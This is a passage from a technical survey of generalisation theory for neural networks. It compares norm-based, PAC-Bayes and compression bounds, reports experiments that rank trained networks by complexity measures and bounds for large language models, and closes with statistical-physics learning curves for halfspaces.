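An extra condition also removes the dependence on depth. The *spectral norm* $\|W\|_\sigma$ of a matrix is the most by which it can lengthen any vector. It is never larger than the Frobenius norm, and the two are equal only if the matrix has rank one, meaning that all its outputs are multiples of a single vector. If a very deep network has a bounded product of Frobenius norms but a product of spectral norms that is not tiny, some early layer must be close to rank one. That layer passes on essentially one number, and the later layers compute a function of that number with limited slope. Such functions have low complexity however many layers compute them. The resulting bound does not depend on depth or width, but it shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

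Golowich and colleagues also prove that any bound for the whole class based on Frobenius norms must be at least of order $R\prod_l\|W_l\|_F/\sqrt n$. If the bound uses only spectral norms, it must also include a factor of the square root of the width.

### The spectrally normalised bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky combine spectral norms with a second measure of each layer. With several classes, the score of an example is the network's output for the correct class minus its largest output for any other. Their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every network and every $\theta>0$, the error is at most the fraction of training examples with scores of at most $\theta$, plus a term of order

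$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}}{\theta\,n}\;\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_\sigma\left(\sum_{l=1}^L\left(\frac{\|W_l-M_l\|_{\mathrm{rows}}}{\|W_l\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n},$$

up to logarithms of $n$ and the width, for activation functions of slope at most 1 with $\phi(0)=0$.

The first fraction is at most $R/(\theta\sqrt n)$, as for a linear classifier. The product of spectral norms limits how far the output can move when the input moves by 1. In the last factor, $M_l$ is a reference matrix chosen before training, such as zero or the initial weights, and $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{rows}}$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows. With $M_l=0$, the ratio for a layer is 1 if only one unit has nonzero weights, and it equals the number of units if their weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long. For one layer with one output, the expression reduces to the linear bound,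 $\|w\|R/(\theta\sqrt n)$.

The exponents come from the proof, which approximates each layer by one from a finite list. An error in one layer is multiplied by at most the product of the spectral norms of the layers after it, so some layers need a finer list than others. The proof divides the permitted error between the layers to make the combined list as short as possible, and this division gives the powers 2/3 and 3/2.

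Dividing by $\theta$ is essential because, with $\phi(t)=\max(0,t)$, doubling the weights of one layer doubles every score without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a margin bound without the norms would therefore be invalid. In the bound above with $M_l=0$, the product and the threshold both double, so the factors of two cancel. The theorem does not imply that training finds networks with large scores relative to their norms, and Bartlett and colleagues list this as an open question.

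### How the product grows in ten layers

The table compares the bounds for two networks with ten layers. In the first, every layer has one active unit and norm 2. In the second, every layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, with random Gaussian weights of variance 2/1,000, a common way to initialise a network. Each of its layers has a Frobenius norm of about 44.7 and a spectral norm of about 2.83. Each entry in the table is the factor that multiplies $R/\sqrt n$ in the bound, with $\theta=1$ and without logarithms or unspecified constants.

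| Bound | One active unit per layer | 1,000 random units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 740,000 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |
| Golowich and colleagues | 4,800 | $1.5\times10^{17}$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues, $M_l=0$ | 32,000 | $5.2\times10^8$ |

In the first network, the product of norms is accurate, because the network can multiply its signal by up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Its scores can be that much larger as well, so a larger $\theta$ can compensate. In the random network, the product of spectral norms is 32,768 and the product of Frobenius norms is $3.2\times10^{16}$, but a typical input comes out at about its original length. A signal would grow by the full product of spectral norms only if each layer received its input in exactly the direction it stretches most, which hardly ever happens with random layers.

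The random network is also untrained, so its large norms do not come from fitting the data. Using the initial weights as the reference matrices partly corrects for this. If training moves each unit's weight vector by 0.01 and leaves the spectral norms unchanged, the factor falls from $5.2\times10^8$ to $3.7\times10^6$. The factor still includes the product of spectral norms, and bringing the term below 1 would still take about $10^{13}$ examples.

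### Distance from the initial weights

More recent bounds for networks with one hidden layer depend on how far training moves the weights. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proves one that does not depend on the width, but it holds only for smooth activation functions, so it does not cover $\max(0,t)$, which has a kink at $t=0$.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, allow any activation function of limited slope. For a network with one output, $m$ hidden units and initial weights $w_j^{(0)}$, their bound on the gap in a loss of slope 1 is of order

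$$\frac{\|v\|}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^m\phi\big(w_j^{(0)}\!\cdot x_i\big)^2}\;+\;\frac R{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^m|v_j|\,\big\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\big\|,$$

up to logarithms and a confidence term. The first term is the cost of fitting the output weights to the initial, random hidden units. It does not grow with the width if the initial weights have variance proportional to $1/m$. The second is a *path norm*, which multiplies the distance each hidden unit has moved by the size of its output weight.

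Earlier bounds multiplied the Euclidean norm of the output weights by the Euclidean distance the hidden weights moved during training. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path norm is never larger than this product, and it can be much smaller. For example, if a network has 10,000 hidden units with output weights of 0.01, and training moves the weights of only one unit, by a distance of 1, then the product is 1 and the path norm is 0.01.

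To prove the bound, Lei and Xie group the hidden units by how far they have moved, in steps that double, and divide each unit's change in output by the distance it moved. Taking a union over all the units and steps then adds only a logarithm. Their lower bound matches the version with the product up to a logarithm, provided the permitted movement is well above the length of the shortest initial weight vector. They report bounds below 1 for very wide networks on two-class image tasks. The theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer, so it avoids the product over many layers that dominates the ten-layer example.

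### Bounds for each trained network

For deep networks, Li and Xu replace the product with a sum. Their bound, introduced earlier as an alternative to uniform convergence, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^L(m_l+m_{l-1})\,r_l}\,,$$

where $m_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$, $m_0=d$, and $r_l$ is the effective number of directions in which the inputs to layer $l$ vary over the data. The norms of the layers affect only which directions are large enough to count and how much each one costs, and the cost is logarithmic. Doubling all ten layers in the example above multiplies the product of norms by 1,024, but $\ln1{,}024$ is only about 7. Replacing each logarithm $\ln(1+x)$ in the proof by the larger number $x$ gives back a bound with a product of spectral norms.

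This improves the dependence on norms exponentially, but the bound again depends on the width. If ten layers of 1,000 units each receive inputs with 20 effective directions, the sum is 400,000 and the bound is vacuous for 60,000 examples. The bound becomes informative only when the number of effective directions falls quickly as the layers get wider. Computing it from the training sample alone also requires the unverified condition mentioned earlier.

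*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) improves a different part of the argument. A PAC-Bayes bound for a network adds random noise to its weights and requires that, with probability at least 1/2, no output changes by more than $\theta/4$ on any input. The more noise the network tolerates, the smaller the bound. Earlier proofs used equal noise in every weight, so the most sensitive weights limited the noise everywhere. They also bounded the noise's effect using the spectral norm of a random matrix, which grows with the square root of the width. Yi and colleagues let the noise vary by direction and choose it to minimise the bound, using a matrix that describes how sensitive the outputs are to the noise. They recover the earlier bounds as special cases and describe the new ones as comparable or tighter. The improvement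 depends on finding a sensitivity matrix that satisfies the condition on the outputs and still allows substantial noise.

Another approach considers only the weights that training passes through. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most bounds of this type have the form

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of the path}+\text{dependence of the path on the data}+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

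The second term is needed because the set of classifiers is chosen after seeing the sample, whereas the ordinary union bound requires a set fixed in advance. The term measures how much information the path contains about the training examples, and it is intractable for practical training algorithms. The latest results in the survey replace it with the assumption that the path is stable, meaning that changing a few training examples moves it only slightly.

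## Margin, norm and description-length bounds computed on trained networks

After training a network, we can measure its norms and margins and use them to compute a bound. To explain generalisation, the bound should be below 1, shrink as the training set grows, and rank networks in the order of their errors on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter also want it to hold for the trained network itself, not a modified version of it. In 2019 they knew of no bound that met all their criteria.

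A held-out test set estimates the error precisely, but the estimate depends on every detail of the trained weights and the data, whereas the VC dimension depends on almost none of them. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a satisfactory theory must lie between these extremes, and that only experiments can show whether a particular bound explains generalisation in practice.

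### Two exact fits to MNIST

Linear models provide the simplest test. An exact fit found by gradient descent from $w=0$ is a weighted sum of the training inputs, as shown earlier. Any other exact fit differs from it by a vector orthogonal to all those inputs, which increases the norm, so gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest norm. Zhang and colleagues report this norm for their two fits to MNIST. The fit on raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%, while the fit on wavelet features had a larger norm, about 390, but a lower test error of 0.6%.

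This does not contradict the norm bounds, which depend on $\|w\|R/\theta$ rather than on $\|w\|$ alone. But with a Gaussian kernel every feature vector has length 1, so the difference in norm cannot come from a difference in $R$. For $\theta=1$ and 60,000 images, the term $2\|w\|R/(\theta\sqrt n)$ would be 1.8 for raw pixels and 3.2 for wavelets. Both values are vacuous and in the wrong order.

The norm alone does not show whether a fit predicts well on new data. Suppose a Gaussian kernel is so narrow that the feature vectors of different images are almost orthogonal. In a two-class task with labels ±1, the minimum-norm exact fit to 60,000 images then has norm $\sqrt{60{,}000}\approx245$. This fit has learned nothing, since it gives every new image a score close to 0, but its norm still lies between 220 and 390.

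Comparing norms is more useful when the features stay the same. Zhang and colleagues note that forcing the fit to reproduce random labels on the test images makes the norm significantly larger than the minimum. We can therefore use the norm to distinguish a good fit from a deliberately bad one in the same feature space, but not to determine which features suit handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the minimum norm is "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

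### Norm bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter kept the architecture fixed and varied the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, updating the weights after each example. They stopped training when the correct digit's score exceeded all others by at least 10 on 99% of the training images. This let them use the same threshold, $\theta=10$, at every sample size.

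The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training images. The spectrally normalised bound of Bartlett and colleagues, and a related bound with the same product of spectral norms, grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as many images, the test error fell by 63% and the bounds became almost five times as large.

The measured norms roughly account for this growth. The product of the five spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$, so a typical layer's spectral norm grew like $n^{0.2}$. The distance between the trained and initial weights grew at least like $n^{0.4}$, so the ratio of this distance to a layer's spectral norm grew at least like $n^{0.2}$. The bound is proportional to the product times this ratio, divided by $\sqrt n$, which gives $n^{1+0.2-0.5}=n^{0.7}$.

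Replacing the initial weights with another fixed reference point would not have helped, because two networks that started from the same weights but trained on different samples also ended up further apart as $n$ grew. They could not both stay close to any fixed point. Raising $\theta$ did not remove the growth either. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, where each update averages over many examples, so the result depends on how the network was trained.

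For a network of fixed size, the VC bound at least shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so in these experiments replacing the number of weights with norms made the bound scale worse with the amount of data.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Even a vacuous bound might rank networks correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested how well more than 40 complexity measures do this. They trained $3^7=2{,}187$ convolutional networks on CIFAR10, using every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, optimiser, depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Repetitions and a second dataset of house numbers brought the total above 10,000 networks.

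They trained the networks to nearly the same training loss and compared each measure with the generalisation gap using *Kendall's τ*, the fraction of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the fraction it ranks wrongly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an uninformative one and −1 for an exactly reversed one.

A measure can score well even if it reflects only one influential choice. For example, a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise at random would reach a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in a single choice and averaged the results over the seven choices. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this average.

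| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average over single changes | Changes in depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Euclidean norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| 1/margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.758 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |
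| True gap with added noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 |

The spectral bound ranks about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. Much of this failure comes from depth, because the deeper networks in this collection generalised better but had larger products of norms. The number of weights fails for the same reason. Distance from the initial weights also tends to rank networks in the wrong order, although several theorems use it to tighten their bounds.

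The margin in the table is the difference in score between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, at the tenth percentile of the training images. Larger margins were weakly associated with smaller generalisation gaps, but the relationship reversed for changes in dropout (τ = −0.593). The *path norm*, which combines the products of the weights along every path from an input to an output, did better, ranking about 69% of pairs correctly.

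*Sharpness* measures how little the weights have to change before the training error rises to 10%. The version that scales each change to the size of the weight had the best result in the table, apart from the true gap with added noise (standard deviation two percentage points). It also beat the noisy gap in comparisons where only one hyperparameter changed. This supports sharpness as a predictor within this family of networks, but does not establish that it causes the gap, because a change in the learning rate, for instance, can affect both.

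Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averages hide failures. They evaluated 24 of these measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks, again using CIFAR10 and images of house numbers. Each test compared two settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three, with ten random starts for each setting. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one such comparison.

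This standard is severe, since a measure fails it after one bad comparison out of many. But many measures failed in most of the comparisons that changed depth. Changes in width were hard to test because the networks were so overparameterised that width barely affected the gap. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. But some measures based on Frobenius norms grew with the sample size, mainly in shallow, narrow networks. Norm bounds can therefore fail by growing with the sample size, as they did in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, but they do not always do so.

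Later experiments are also evidence against the path norm, the best of the norms in the table. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on up to 50,000 pictures of clothing. With the optimiser SGD with momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the optimiser Adam at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1, with no consistent trend. Reducing Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised the path norm to between 100,000 and a million, while the test error barely changed.

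Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimiser, since different optimisers find different networks. But they also prove a result about networks whose outputs do not change when their weights are rescaled, which is approximately true of many networks with normalisation layers. For these networks, a suitable schedule of growing learning rates produces exactly the same classifier at every step as ordinary training, with weights that can be arbitrarily larger. A measure that depends on the size of the weights can therefore change even though the predictions stay the same.

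### What a short description guarantees

Description-length bounds replace norms with the number of bits needed to specify the classifier. They use a code, chosen before seeing any data, that gives each classifier its own string of bits, with no string being the beginning of another. At most $2^k$ classifiers therefore have strings of $k$ bits or fewer. If the labels of $n$ examples are coin flips, each classifier matches all of them with probability $2^{-n}$, so the probability that at least one classifier of at most $k$ bits matches them all is at most $2^{k-n}$.

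If $n=60{,}000$ binary labels are chosen by fair coin flips, the chance that some classifier describable in $k=5{,}000$ bits fits them all is at most $2^{k-n}=2^{-55{,}000}$. A classifier that fits 60,000 labels and takes only 5,000 bits to describe therefore almost certainly captures a real pattern in them.

The weighted union bound introduced earlier turns this into a guarantee. In a code of this kind, the shares $2^{-k(h)}$ add up to at most 1, where $k(h)$ is the number of bits for classifier $h$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the code satisfies

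$$\mathrm{err}_D(h)\le\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{k(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With a 5,000-bit description, 60,000 training examples and 99% confidence, the square root is 0.17. Without the term in $\delta$, it is below 1 when the description is shorter than 2.9 bits per training example, and below 0.1 when the description is shorter than 0.029 bits per example.

The code can use anything fixed in advance, including the architecture and the random numbers that generate the initial weights, so it only has to describe the changes made by training. Researchers therefore restrict training to a few adjustable numbers, round them and compress the result. The guarantee covers the classifier decoded from the compressed file, which may be much worse than an ordinary network of the same design.

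### Networks with random weights

Real-valued weights have no finite description in general, so PAC-Bayes bounds use a distribution $Q$ over weight vectors instead of a single vector. The description length is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the average under $Q$ of $\ln(Q/P)$, where $P$ is a distribution fixed before seeing the data. If $P$ is uniform over some region and $Q$ is uniform over a thousandth of it, the divergence is $\ln1{,}000$, or about ten bits. A large region of good weights therefore has a short description.

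Writing $\mathrm{err}(Q)$ for the average error of classifiers drawn from $Q$, a simple form of the theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_D(Q)\le\mathrm{err}_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}} .$$

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this approach to get the first bounds below 1 for modern networks with many more weights than examples. The task was to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 55,000 training images and between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights. They trained each network in the usual way, then gave every weight its own Gaussian noise and adjusted the weights and noise levels to minimise the bound. $P$ was a Gaussian centred on the initial weights.

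For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the divergence was 5,144 and the randomised network had a training error of 2.8%. The formula above gives a bound of 24.5%. Dziugaite and Roy obtained 16.1% by using a version that is tighter at low training errors. Across their six networks, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%.

These bounds apply only to the error rate of a randomised network, which draws new weights for every prediction. The randomised networks had test errors of 3.2% to 3.5%, compared with 1.3% to 1.8% for the original ones. When the labels were random, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous, as it should be. The bounds did not rank the networks well. The network with the lowest test error before randomisation had a bound of 20.1%, and one of the two with the highest test error had the smallest bound.

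Zhang and Louis found a similar weakness in a PAC-Bayes measure that had scored reasonably well in the earlier correlation study. Its values were almost the same on MNIST, clothing pictures and CIFAR10, although the test errors differed greatly.

A version that leaves out training was more successful. Let $P$ be the distribution of random weights and $Q$ the same distribution restricted to weights that fit all the training labels. The divergence is then $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that random weights fit the labels. If $p=e^{-1{,}000}$ and $n=10{,}000$, for example, the sharper theorem gives an error bound of about 10%. On two-class versions of the three datasets, this bound ranked the datasets correctly by error and was close to the measured errors.

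The bound covers the classification error of a random network that happens to fit the data. Zhang and Louis approximate $p$ using a Gaussian process. The result cannot reflect the choice of optimiser or any features that a network learns during training. It is evidence that the architecture alone favours labels like these, but it does not explain why the trained network generalises.

### Tight bounds on compressed image classifiers

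In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the tightest compression bounds then available for image classifiers, and argued that such bounds can explain generalisation. Zhang and Louis separately examined the two parts of these bounds, the compressed network's training error and its description length. The training error was large and rose towards the network's test error as the training set grew. The description length hardly changed with the amount of data on either MNIST or CIFAR10.

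The guarantee still holds when the description length is constant, because the penalty is divided by $n$ and so shrinks as $n$ grows. But if most of the bound is the compressed network's training error, the bound mainly reflects the accuracy lost in compression. Ordinary networks often have a training error near zero, so that part of the bound does little to explain why they generalise.

### Language models, by document and by token

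Researchers usually score a language model by its *log loss*, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct next token. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) computed the first bounds for language models that beat random guessing. They counted each document as one example because the bounds require independent examples.

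The log loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. They therefore mixed the model's predictions with a uniform guess, which receives a share $\alpha$. With $V$ possible tokens, the loss then stays within a range of width

$$\Delta=\log_2\left(1+\frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right),$$

and the description-length bound holds with its square root multiplied by $\Delta$.

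One experiment used a compressed version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million weights. Training adjusted only a small set of numbers, which a random projection mapped to low-rank changes in the weights. The bound on the log loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The bound on the rate of wrong next-token predictions was 96.4%, which is better than guessing among about 50,000 tokens but very weak.

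These figures apply to the compressed model with the uniform guess mixed in. Its measured log loss on new text was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. A normally trained GPT-2 of the same size had a loss of 4.35 bits, so it typically gave the correct token about 70 times as much probability as the compressed model did. The bound for the normally trained model was a vacuous 70.76 bits.

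Lotfi and colleagues also reported better bounds for larger models and concluded that larger models find more compressible solutions. The evidence is thin, since the bounds for five sizes up to 849 million weights all lay between 11.95 and 12.12 bits and did not fall steadily as size increased. The bounds on wrong predictions showed no clear trend either. But the larger models had much less tuning, so more tuning may lower their bounds.

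Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents as data points. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the bound uses Azuma's inequality in place of Hoeffding's. Azuma's inequality covers sums in which each term has mean zero given everything before it. Here each term is the expected loss on the next token, given the preceding text, minus the loss on the token that actually followed. The square-root term keeps the same form, with $n$ now the number of tokens.

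Counting tokens rather than documents as examples makes the penalty much smaller. Meta's LLaMA2-70B has 70 billion weights, which take about 140 billion bits if each is rounded to two bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 and $\alpha=0.1$, the penalty is about 3.6 bits per token, well below the 15 bits of uniform guessing. If only documents of 1,000 tokens counted as examples, it would be about 115 bits. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA models with up to 70 billion weights, which others had already rounded to between two and four bits each. Unlike the compressed GPT-2, these models write good text and needed no special training.

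The guarantee again applies to the log loss of a compressed model, this time the rounded one, with a uniform guess mixed in. It holds only for the contexts in the sample, with the next token redrawn, so unlike a bound on new documents, it does not limit the loss on contexts outside the sample.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow a typical context, so a model cannot do well on newly drawn tokens by memorising the one it saw. They also estimated the loss on such tokens for several GPT-2 models, using LLaMA2-7B to generate them. The estimates had a 97.9% correlation with the models' average accuracy on other tasks. This is evidence that the theorem bounds a relevant quantity, but not that the bound is accurate.

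In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues refined the token-level approach for models whose size grows in proportion to their training data. Their bound on the log loss of models with rounded weights accounts for the variance of the loss. The bound improves with scale because larger models have less variable losses and rounding degrades them less.

### Transferring a guarantee to the original network

A guarantee for a compressed or randomised network can also yield one for the original. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, train a second network, the *surrogate*, that has a good bound of its own. Whenever the original network $f$ mislabels a point, either the surrogate $h$ mislabels it too or the two disagree. Therefore

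$$\mathrm{err}_D(f)\le\mathrm{err}_D(h)+\Pr[f(x)\ne h(x)] .$$

Estimating the probability of disagreement takes fresh inputs but no labels. The resulting bound applies to the classification error of the original network, whatever the network's architecture or training method. The table gives average results for a convolutional network on MNIST and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR10, with 99% confidence.

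| Bound on the original network's error | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based bound | $3.1\times10^8$% | $3.8\times10^{21}$% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Measured test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |

The improvement over the norm-based bound is very large, but much of it comes from initial training that the bound does not count as complexity. For CIFAR10, Bazinet and colleagues trained the compressed surrogate on half of the training set before compression began. They then described only the later changes, in about 30 bytes, and computed the bound on the other half. The later training improved the surrogate only slightly, if at all, so its guarantee is close to an ordinary test on held-out images. The bound for the random-subset surrogate, which gives the best results in the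 table, explicitly relies on such a test.

The method also works for text classifiers. Here it bounds the *Huber loss*, a smooth measure of prediction error that could not exceed 0.18 in this experiment. For DistilBERT, a small language model trained to tell positive from negative product reviews, the bound was 0.059 and the measured loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152, only slightly better than the trivial bound of 0.18, and the measured loss was 0.010.

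On MNIST, the disagreement estimate used about 10,800 images that the original network had not trained on. With labels for those images, a standard test-set bound would have put the network's error below about 0.7%, compared with 1.79% for the best surrogate. The surrogate method is most useful when fresh inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. It bounds the original network's error using its agreement with the surrogate, but does not identify what property of the weights or data made either network accurate.

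## Sample sizes calculated for particular data distributions

If we choose the data distribution ourselves, we can calculate how many examples it takes to learn a halfspace and compare that number with $d$.

### Data spread evenly in all directions

Suppose the input distribution is rotationally symmetric, such as uniform on a sphere, and a homogeneous halfspace with weight vector $u$ labels the inputs. Another homogeneous halfspace, whose weight vector makes an angle $\theta$ with $u$, mislabels the points between the two boundaries, so its error is $\theta/\pi$. In high dimensions a random weight vector is usually almost perpendicular to $u$, so its halfspace has an error close to 1/2.

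Philip Long proved in 1995 that learning on the uniform distribution takes at least on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples. A counting argument gives a bound of the same order. Fix the $n\ge d$ inputs and choose $u$ at random. By Cover's formula the learner can see at most $2\big(\frac{e(n-1)}{d-1}\big)^{d-1}$ different labellings, so it can return at most that many halfspaces. Each of these has error at most $\varepsilon$ only if $u$ lies within an angle $\pi\varepsilon$ of it, which has probability at most $\frac12(\sin\pi\varepsilon)^{d-1}$. Therefore

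$$\Pr[\text{error}\le\varepsilon]\ \le\ \left(\frac{e(n-1)}{d-1}\,\sin\pi\varepsilon\right)^{d-1}.$$

In $d$ dimensions, the chance of getting below error $\varepsilon$ with $n$ examples is tiny unless $n$ is at least about $0.12\,d/\varepsilon$. For example, in 10,000 dimensions, the chance of getting below 10% error with 11,800 examples is less than $10^{-38}$.

Here the distribution is fixed, not chosen by an adversary as in the worst-case lower bounds, and the target is random. For a rotationally invariant algorithm, such as the SVM, the bound also holds for any fixed target, because rotating $u$ leaves the input distribution unchanged, so every target is equally hard. Maurer and Pontil's *A Uniform Lower Error Bound for Half-Space Learning* proves a lower bound of this kind for every target halfspace, except on a set of samples with exponentially small probability.

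Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, proved a matching upper bound: on the order of $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples are enough for any homogeneous halfspace that fits the sample. The theorem covers all distributions with mean zero whose density has a concave logarithm, such as Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex sets. These distributions therefore do not require the extra logarithm in the worst-case theory, but they still require the factor $d$, even if the learner may choose which examples to have labelled. Balcan and Long show that this choice reduces the number of labels to roughly $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and that no method can improve on that order.

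### Learning curves from statistical physics

Physicists have calculated the error itself, including the constant factor. They let $n$ and $d$ grow together with $n/d$ fixed, and train one perceptron on labels from another whose weights are random. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) treats training as a random process with a temperature. At temperature zero, training picks a halfspace at random from those that fit the sample.

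The simplest rule to analyse does not try to fit the sample at all. It averages the vectors $y_ix_i$ and uses the result as $w$. If the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every coordinate, this average has length about $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ along $u$ and about $\sqrt{d/n}$ perpendicular to it. The error is therefore

$$\frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\pi d}{2n}}.$$

The table compares this rule with three others. The optimal rule takes a majority vote over all halfspaces that fit the sample.

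| Learning rule | Error for large $n/d$ | Error at $n=10d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average of $y_ix_i$ | $0.40\sqrt{d/n}$ | 12% |
| Random halfspace that fits the sample | $0.62\,d/n$ | 6% |
| Max-margin classifier | $0.50\,d/n$ | 5% |
| Optimal rule | $0.44\,d/n$ | 4% |

The random halfspace has $\sqrt2$ times the error of the optimal rule. Given the sample, the target and the random halfspace are like two independent draws from the same set, so both deviate from its centre. The optimal rule in effect uses the centre, so only the target deviates. *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991) finds that the ratio also approaches $\sqrt2$ when the training labels are noisy.

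These curves give little reason to call the classical theory pessimistic. The held-out-example argument bounds the expected error of the max-margin classifier by about $d/n$ on every distribution, and on evenly spread data the true value is half that. With fewer examples than dimensions, even the optimal rule does badly. For 5,000 examples in 100,000 dimensions, its error is about 44%, not much better than the 48% for one-word emails.

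The calculations originally relied on the *replica method*, which exchanges two limits without proof that the exchange is valid. Jean Barbier and colleagues later proved the formula for the optimal rule.

### Fewer possible weights and noisier labels

Knowing more about the weights can change the shape of the learning curve. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, consider perceptrons whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$. There are $\binom dj$ weight vectors that differ from the correct one in $j$ places, and each has error $\varepsilon_j=\frac1\pi\arccos(1-2j/d)$. The expected number of these that fit all $n$ examples is

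$$\binom dj(1-\varepsilon_j)^n .$$

Adding these up gives a union bound that uses each classifier's own error instead of treating every error as $\varepsilon$. When $n$ exceeds $1.448\,d$, the sum tends to zero as $d$ grows, so only the correct weights fit the sample. For $d=10{,}000$, that is 14,480 examples. The ordinary union bound and the VC bound would require on the order of $d^{3/2}$, or a million, to rule out the last wrong classifier. The number of examples is still proportional to $d$, as it must be, because each label provides at most one bit and the learner needs $d$ bits to identify the weights.

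A stronger restriction can remove this linear dependence. Suppose each of $d$ words appears in an email with probability 1/2, independently, and the learner knows that the correct rule answers $+1$ exactly when every word on some unknown list is present. These rules are halfspaces, and their class has VC dimension $d$. If the correct list is empty, every email is labelled $+1$, so each email rules out the words it lacks. After $n$ emails, about $d/2^n$ words remain possible. With a million words, 30 emails are enough to identify the rule with probability 99.9%. Haussler and colleagues show that other targets in this class are slower to learn, but the natural scale for the sample size is still $\log_2d$ rather than $d$.

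Label noise changes how the sample size depends on the desired accuracy. In the logistic model, the label is $+1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta u\cdot x})$, so a larger $\beta$ means less noise. For Gaussian inputs, *On the sample complexity of estimation in logistic regression* (2023) finds that the number of examples needed to estimate $u$ to within a distance $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $d$ at every noise level. It is on the order of $d/(\beta^2\varepsilon^2)$ when $\beta$ is below about 1, $d/(\beta\varepsilon^2)$ when $\beta$ is between about 1 and $1/\varepsilon$, and $d/\varepsilon$ when $\beta$ is larger.

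### Unequal variances are not enough

Real features usually vary more in some directions than in others, but this does not in general reduce the number of examples needed to learn a halfspace. If we divide one coordinate of every input by 1,000 and multiply its weight by 1,000, all the labels stay the same. The class of halfspaces is also unchanged, so if any halfspace could be the target, learning takes as many examples under an almost flat Gaussian as under a round one. Balcan and Long prove the lower bound of order $d/\varepsilon$ for every distribution with a log-concave density, however unequal its variances.

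The directions in which the data vary little matter less if we know that the target does not depend on them much. A margin requirement makes them matter less because it limits the length of $w$, which prevents the learner from compensating for small inputs with huge weights.

### The margin-adapted dimension

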